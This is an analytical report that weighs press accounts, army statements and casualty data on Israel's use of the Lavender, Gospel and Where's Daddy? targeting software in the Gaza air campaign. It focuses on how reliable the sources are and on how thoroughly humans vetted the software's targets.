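From November, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was inaccurate. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to check for civilians, but little or nothing happened for at least several weeks. The army did not address the model in its reply to The New York Times. It had told The Guardian that it used "a variety of assessment methods" to make the most accurate estimate possible in the circumstances.

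### Strikes after the target had left

An alert from Where's Daddy? was useful only while the man stayed at home. B. said that the air force would come at 5 a.m. and bomb all the houses his team had marked, which could be hours after an alert. Three of Abraham's sources had witnessed a strike on a home where the target was absent. In one case described to him, officers understood that a man was home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

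Eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In mid-November, the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. The strike killed two women, and the money changer survived because he had left.

Nobody can say how often this happened. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this check for junior operatives to save time. Eleven officers told Kingsley that even when the army did review strikes, it rarely tried to count the civilians killed. Without those counts, it could not tell how accurate its casualty estimates were.

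### Airwars' count of the dead

The best outside count for the first weeks comes from Airwars, a London-based group that documents civilian deaths from public reports. Its *Patterns of harm analysis* covers 606 incidents between 7 and 31 October 2023, in which at least 5,139 civilians died. At least 20 civilians died in each of 65 incidents, which together account for 42 per cent of the deaths. The deadliest month Airwars had previously recorded, March 2017 in Iraq, had 26 such incidents.

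More than nine in ten of the women and children killed died in residential buildings. When civilians died alongside family members, at least 15 members of the family died on average. This fits the officers' account of bombing men at home, but Airwars generally cannot tell whom the army was targeting or how it found him. The 65 deadliest incidents may include strikes on senior commanders, strikes based on bad estimates, and strikes that went as planned under a limit of 20 civilian deaths.

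The 606 incidents are also few compared with the roughly 12,000 targets the army hit in the first four weeks. Airwars had another 200 incidents from October still to publish, and some deaths never became public, but many strikes probably killed no civilians. Airwars' average of 8.5 deaths per incident therefore cannot be applied to every strike.

By August 2026, the army's fact-finding mechanism had reviewed about 150 "exceptional operational incidents" from the whole war, according to i24NEWS's *IDF investigates 5 incidents in which civilians were killed during Gaza war* (2026). That is a quarter of the number of incidents Airwars had published for 25 days of October 2023. Kingsley had reported in December 2024 that no one had been charged over the air campaign. Israel National News' *IDF releases findings in 5 major Gaza incidents* (2026) reports criminal investigations into two of the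 five incidents. The five include the strike on World Central Kitchen aid workers and the death of Hind Rajab, a young girl.

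## Testing the reports against the army's denial, the doubts about sources and later investigations

The Lavender article relies on six anonymous sources. Abraham told The New Yorker that the army had drafted all six after 7 October, that they served in its intelligence directorate, and that one was more senior than the other five. Most of them spoke to him because they were critical of the army and knew that he was too. He withheld details that might identify them because they could go to prison. He published no internal document showing how Lavender works or what orders officers had for using it.

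In the comments beneath *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024), an analysis on the law blog Opinio Juris, former American military lawyer Brian Cox argued against relying on such sources. He said readers cannot judge whether an unnamed officer is honest or well informed, yet commentators use these accounts to accuse a state of widespread war crimes. He argued that no court would convict anyone on such "hearsay", and he thought it just as reasonable to suppose that an army that cares about the law had used new technology to improve its targeting.

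Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher and former journalist, replied that people with this kind of information have good reasons to stay anonymous, and that many of their claims match the army's own. But the matching claims are mostly about what the software does and how fast the army was bombing. The army does not agree with the main accusation, that officers skipped checks. Cox applies the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, but a reader who only wants to know what probably happened needs less proof.

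The outlets' politics matter mainly because they may have influenced what the reports left out. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast from late 2025, Abraham says he finds most of his sources through chains of introductions. He may talk to someone for six hours and use very little of it, because the stories focus on exposing war crimes. He could easily have left out an officer who described careful checks, and people who introduce one another may come from the same few units. However, the Lavender article does include officers who defended the method, and one who said the bombing of junior operatives soon stopped.

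When Abraham has only testimony, he wants at least three sources for a claim, and often gets four or five. The article visibly meets this standard for some claims, such as the 37,000 figure, which four officers confirmed, but not for others. The 20-second figure and the lowered threshold come from B. alone, and the 1,200 names come only from another officer, who says he added them himself. Other sources may have confirmed these details without being cited, but it is safer to read each as one man's experience.

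Abraham's summaries also vary. In 2024 he said the male-only check applied "in certain areas" of the army. In the podcast he called it the only supervision of Lavender's choices for many months, apart from the limit on civilian deaths. The 2024 version is narrower and closer to the date of the interviews, and later reporting fits it better.

The Guardian published its own article on the same day, but it relied on the same six officers for the central claims, so it is not independent confirmation. Abraham's outlets had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper before publication, as Fortune (2024) also noted. The Guardian's editors evidently found the accounts credible, and they obtained a detailed reply from the army.

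Abraham tells sceptics that larger newspapers later confirmed his reporting. A separate story in 2025 also tested his reliability. He reported that Unit 8200 was storing a huge archive of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. By his account, Microsoft checked, confirmed the report and cut off the unit's access. The company had its own records and a commercial reason to find him wrong. This isn't direct evidence about Lavender, but it makes it harder to dismiss him as a reporter who prints whatever critics of the army tell him.

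### The military censor

Israeli law required the outlets to submit the Lavender article to the military censor. According to the podcast, a military officer goes through an article with an editor by telephone, paragraph by paragraph, and says which words or lines to delete. The editors get nothing in writing, and the law forbids them to reveal what they had to cut. They can argue, bring in lawyers or drop the story. They can also keep a passage by showing that someone has already published the information, which may be one reason the article relies on Sariel's book.

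The censor's approval does not show that the article is true, because censors look for security secrets and could pass a false story that contained none. It is also impossible to tell which side the cuts favoured. Abraham believes the reality is worse than what he manages to publish, but a censor protecting secret methods could also have removed details that would have made the checks look more thorough.

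Censored material sometimes comes out later. GIJN reports that in January 2024 the outlets struggled to get a story past the censor about bombs that release lethal gas in Gaza's tunnels. The censor later allowed a much more detailed version. In 2024, the censor blocked more than twice as many articles outright as the 613 it blocked in 2023.

### What the army denies and what it confirms

In its April 2024 statement to The Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. UPI (2024) reported that an army spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended its use four days later.

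The army gave a longer explanation in June 2024, in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), and last updated it on 19 October 2026. The document still calls Lavender a database, but it does not repeat the denial about prediction. It denies that Lavender and the Gospel "autonomously select" targets, or that the army uses them to break international law.

Abraham's sources would accept part of this, since they said that an officer approved every name, but they objected that the approval was nearly worthless. The April statement also rejected "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". That denial could be true even if the army had bombed several thousand people at home.

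The army confirms that the Gospel and Lavender exist and that analysts use them. It says that the Gospel directs analysts to physical objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation", so it accepts that software singles out buildings that seem more likely to have a military link. It describes Lavender as a way of connecting data about operatives, and says that a person's inclusion cannot be the sole basis for treating him as a target. The army therefore accepts that Lavender may include people who are not militants, but it does not explain how a person comes to be included.

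The written rules contain substantial safeguards. A trained analyst must examine the basis for each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander must decide whether to strike. Someone must also assess the expected civilian harm for each strike individually. Under these rules, an officer who approved a man as a target after checking only that he was male would have broken orders.

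Much of the explanation describes what the rules require, but the army also claims that in practice an analyst "always" identifies the target. It gives no figures that would let outsiders test this. The most useful figure would be the share of Lavender's suggestions that analysts rejected. If they rejected one name in three, they were probably investigating, but a rate of one in a thousand would mean they probably were not, unless the software was extraordinarily good. Neither statement mentions the "Where's Daddy?" system.

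The army's description of Lavender is hard to reconcile with a lecture that one of its officers gave at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. The speaker, introduced as Colonel Yoav, worked on data science and AI in Unit 8200. He said that in the 2021 war the army had used software that started from known members of a group, looked for people who resembled them and ranked the results. Officers then set a threshold. The Guardian reported on the lecture in April 2024, soon after the Lavender article. The colonel also said that people made the final decisions, as the army maintains.

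He did not call the software Lavender, but Human Rights Watch inferred from his presentation how Lavender probably learns. Whether he meant Lavender or a related tool, ranking people by their resemblance to known militants is, in the ordinary sense, predicting who is a militant. The April denial could still be literally true if the army had stopped using the tool by 2024, or if separate software did the ranking and Lavender only stored the results. But the lecture makes it very unlikely that Abraham's sources invented the idea of a score and a threshold.

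### The Washington Post investigation

A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Many of them were anonymous, and some may also have spoken to Abraham. Three said that Unit 8200 had developed Lavender in 2020 and that the system scored people by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. That date is before the 2021 war, which makes it more likely that the colonel was talking about Lavender.

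The same people said a score could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phones and addresses, or appeared in Hamas files. The first two are examples from Sariel's book, so Lavender apparently did use features that would have become less reliable once the war displaced most of Gaza's population. The third is new, and is much better evidence that a man is a militant.

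The three accounts of what had to happen before the army accepted a Lavender suggestion differ as follows:

| | The army's rules | Abraham's sources | The Post's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support needed besides Lavender | An analyst's own examination of the intelligence | For junior operatives, a check that the target was male | Two items of human-derived intelligence before the war, then one; at certain times, only that the target was male |
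| Time spent | No figure | About 20 seconds, according to B. | Three minutes to five hours, for both Lavender and the Gospel |

One of the Post's sources said that early in the war the army "cut the work in half", which he thought acceptable, but "then they sometimes cut all the work". If he is right, there was a rule requiring corroboration, as the army says, and officers sometimes ignored it, as Abraham's sources say. An intelligence officer told the Post that in some cases poorly trained soldiers in the army's Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. In the Lavender article, Abraham's sources describe a worse and more consistent practice, with general permission from above to skip the checks.

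Even the Post's minimum of three minutes is nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds, though B. may have worked in a different unit or timed only one stage. The range is too wide to show how long vetting normally took. The army's target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If 100 of them were vetting names at any one time, 37,000 names would take less than a day at three minutes each, or 77 days at five hours each.

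The intelligence officer also described a check that Abraham's account does not mention. The army obtained live photographs of people inside their homes, by a method he would not explain, and facial recognition software compared them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate. Wherever the army used this check, the check should have caught the mistake that B. considered most common, in which an operative had given his phone to someone else. It could not show that the man was still an active member, which worried some soldiers. The Post, too, calls Lavender a database here, and a database whose entries carry scores would fit most of what both sides say.

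The army stresses the role of the commander who makes the final decision. But a former senior official said that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. An internal audit found that software for processing Arabic misunderstood slang, and one program could not tell whether "watermelon" meant the fruit or was Hamas code for a bomb. A commander who did not know that a finding came from such software had no reason to doubt it.

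The Post's reporting also casts doubt on the claim that officers assessed civilian harm individually for each strike. The army ordered the intelligence officer's unit to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza with a program that used the kind of district-wide phone count The New York Times described. If a building's estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less of its normal level, the program showed a green light, and the unit could pass the building to a commander. A building that normally housed 40 people could show green with ten people expected inside. The commander still had to decide whether to strike, but the estimate he received was a district average.

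Two people told the Post that the army used the Gospel to refill its stock of targets when it ran low, as Abraham had suggested in November 2023. They spoke of hundreds of additional targets, a small part of the more than 15,000 the army had struck by 10 November. The army told the newspaper that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate.

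### How outside analysts weighed the two accounts

Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, was sceptical at first. Writing about the Gospel in February 2024, he rated as "low" the odds that even the Israeli army would use such a sophisticated and autonomous system. He argued that soldiers do not trust AI enough and that commanders would want several people to cross-check its output, which would use up some of the time it saved. He thought it much more likely that software found patterns and people created the targets.

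The Post's reporting suggests why several officers' doubts about the software may not have been much of a safeguard. According to three people, Unit 8200 had removed several leaders whom it considered resistant to AI.

By July 2024 Sylvia had partly changed his mind. In his second commentary for RUSI, he wrote that the Lavender reporting had "challenged many assumptions", though its facts remained contentious and nobody could fully check them without access to the systems. He now thought it unlikely that a lawyer had examined every strike rigorously, and more likely that commanders had relied on fixed limits for civilian deaths. In *The Israeli Military’s Use of AI in Gaza* (2025), he goes further, calling it "clear" that the army was using AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it.

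Sylvia never saw the systems. He changed his mind because of the press reports and the number of targets the army struck, so his later view does not further confirm the reports. The number of targets is also weaker evidence than he suggests, because many of the early targets came from the stock the army had built up before the war.

Elliott reconciles the two sides by separating design from use. He argues that the army describes what the tools are for and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened in the war. This fits well with the Post's later account that the army halved its corroboration requirement and soldiers sometimes ignored it. But it doesn't reconcile the officers' accounts with the army's April denial that any software is meant to predict who is a terrorist, because that denial is about design.

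Elliott also finds it implausible, given the pace of the bombing, that lawyers could have reviewed targets diligently. The air force reported 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Starting from an estimate of at most 50 lawyers for the command responsible for Gaza, he supposes that ten were reviewing targets at any one time. On his figures, each lawyer had about 17 minutes per target, or about 27 minutes using the army spokesperson's lower count of 2,687 targets in five days. Both are hurried, but much longer than 20 seconds. Cox adds that the law does not require a lawyer to review every target, since commanders can apply the rules themselves. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool in those first days, so the pace is weak evidence of how officers used it later.

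### Further witnesses and the database of militants

Sophia Goodfriend reported in the London Review of Books in autumn 2024 that her own intelligence sources had confirmed that the army used all three tools widely in Gaza. Her most detailed witness, a reservist she calls David, served in a surveillance unit that began choosing targets after 7 October. Many of the people it had been watching had no part in Hamas's military operations, but the unit now treated them as possible targets. "They wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards," he said. He does not attribute his unit's lists to Lavender. His account supports B.'s description of the pressure for targets and suggests that the army could produce bad lists without a scoring system.

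Debate over the systems' significance continued in 2026. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Kurz, 2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender violates the laws of war. Because the army keeps the software secret, any such finding depends heavily on how accurate the press reports are.

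An August 2025 investigation provides harder evidence about the number of militants. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint project with Local Call and The Guardian, uses figures from a classified database whose existence the army confirmed. As of May 2025, the database named 47,653 people as active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad and listed about 8,900 of them as certainly or probably dead. According to the sources, the names came from the groups' own documents, which the journalists could not verify. This appears to be a different list from Lavender's, compiled in a different way.

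The database makes the 90 per cent figure easier to believe. That figure implies 33,300 militants on Lavender's list, and the database contains more names than that, with 34,973 for Hamas and 12,702 for Islamic Jihad. But American intelligence estimates that Hamas recruited 15,000 people during the war. If the database includes all of them, only about 32,700 of the people in it belonged to either group before the war, slightly fewer than 33,300.

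Even if all 8,900 dead militants in the database had been on Lavender's list, they would make up just under a quarter of the 37,000 people on it. The true number of dead militants is probably higher, because the database leaves out those the army could not identify by name.

The 83 per cent in the headline comes from comparing the 8,900 with a total of 53,000 deaths. That total includes the families of correctly identified militants, people shot by ground troops and people who died in strikes on tunnels and towers, so the figure is not Lavender's error rate. Even if Lavender had been right about every man it marked, most of the dead could still have been civilians.

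The army did not dispute these figures when it first replied to +972 Magazine and Local Call. Three weeks later, after The Guardian had asked about the same data, it said it wanted to "rephrase" its response and called the figures incorrect, but gave no alternative figures.

The army could check Lavender's accuracy by counting how many of the 37,000 names from the autumn of 2023 also appear among the 47,653 in the database. Gaps in the captured documents would make some correct marks look wrong, and the army would have to exclude any names it had added to the database because Lavender had marked them. Even so, this would be a much better test than the original sample of several hundred, because it would cover the whole list and use evidence the analysts did not have at the time. The army has published neither list.
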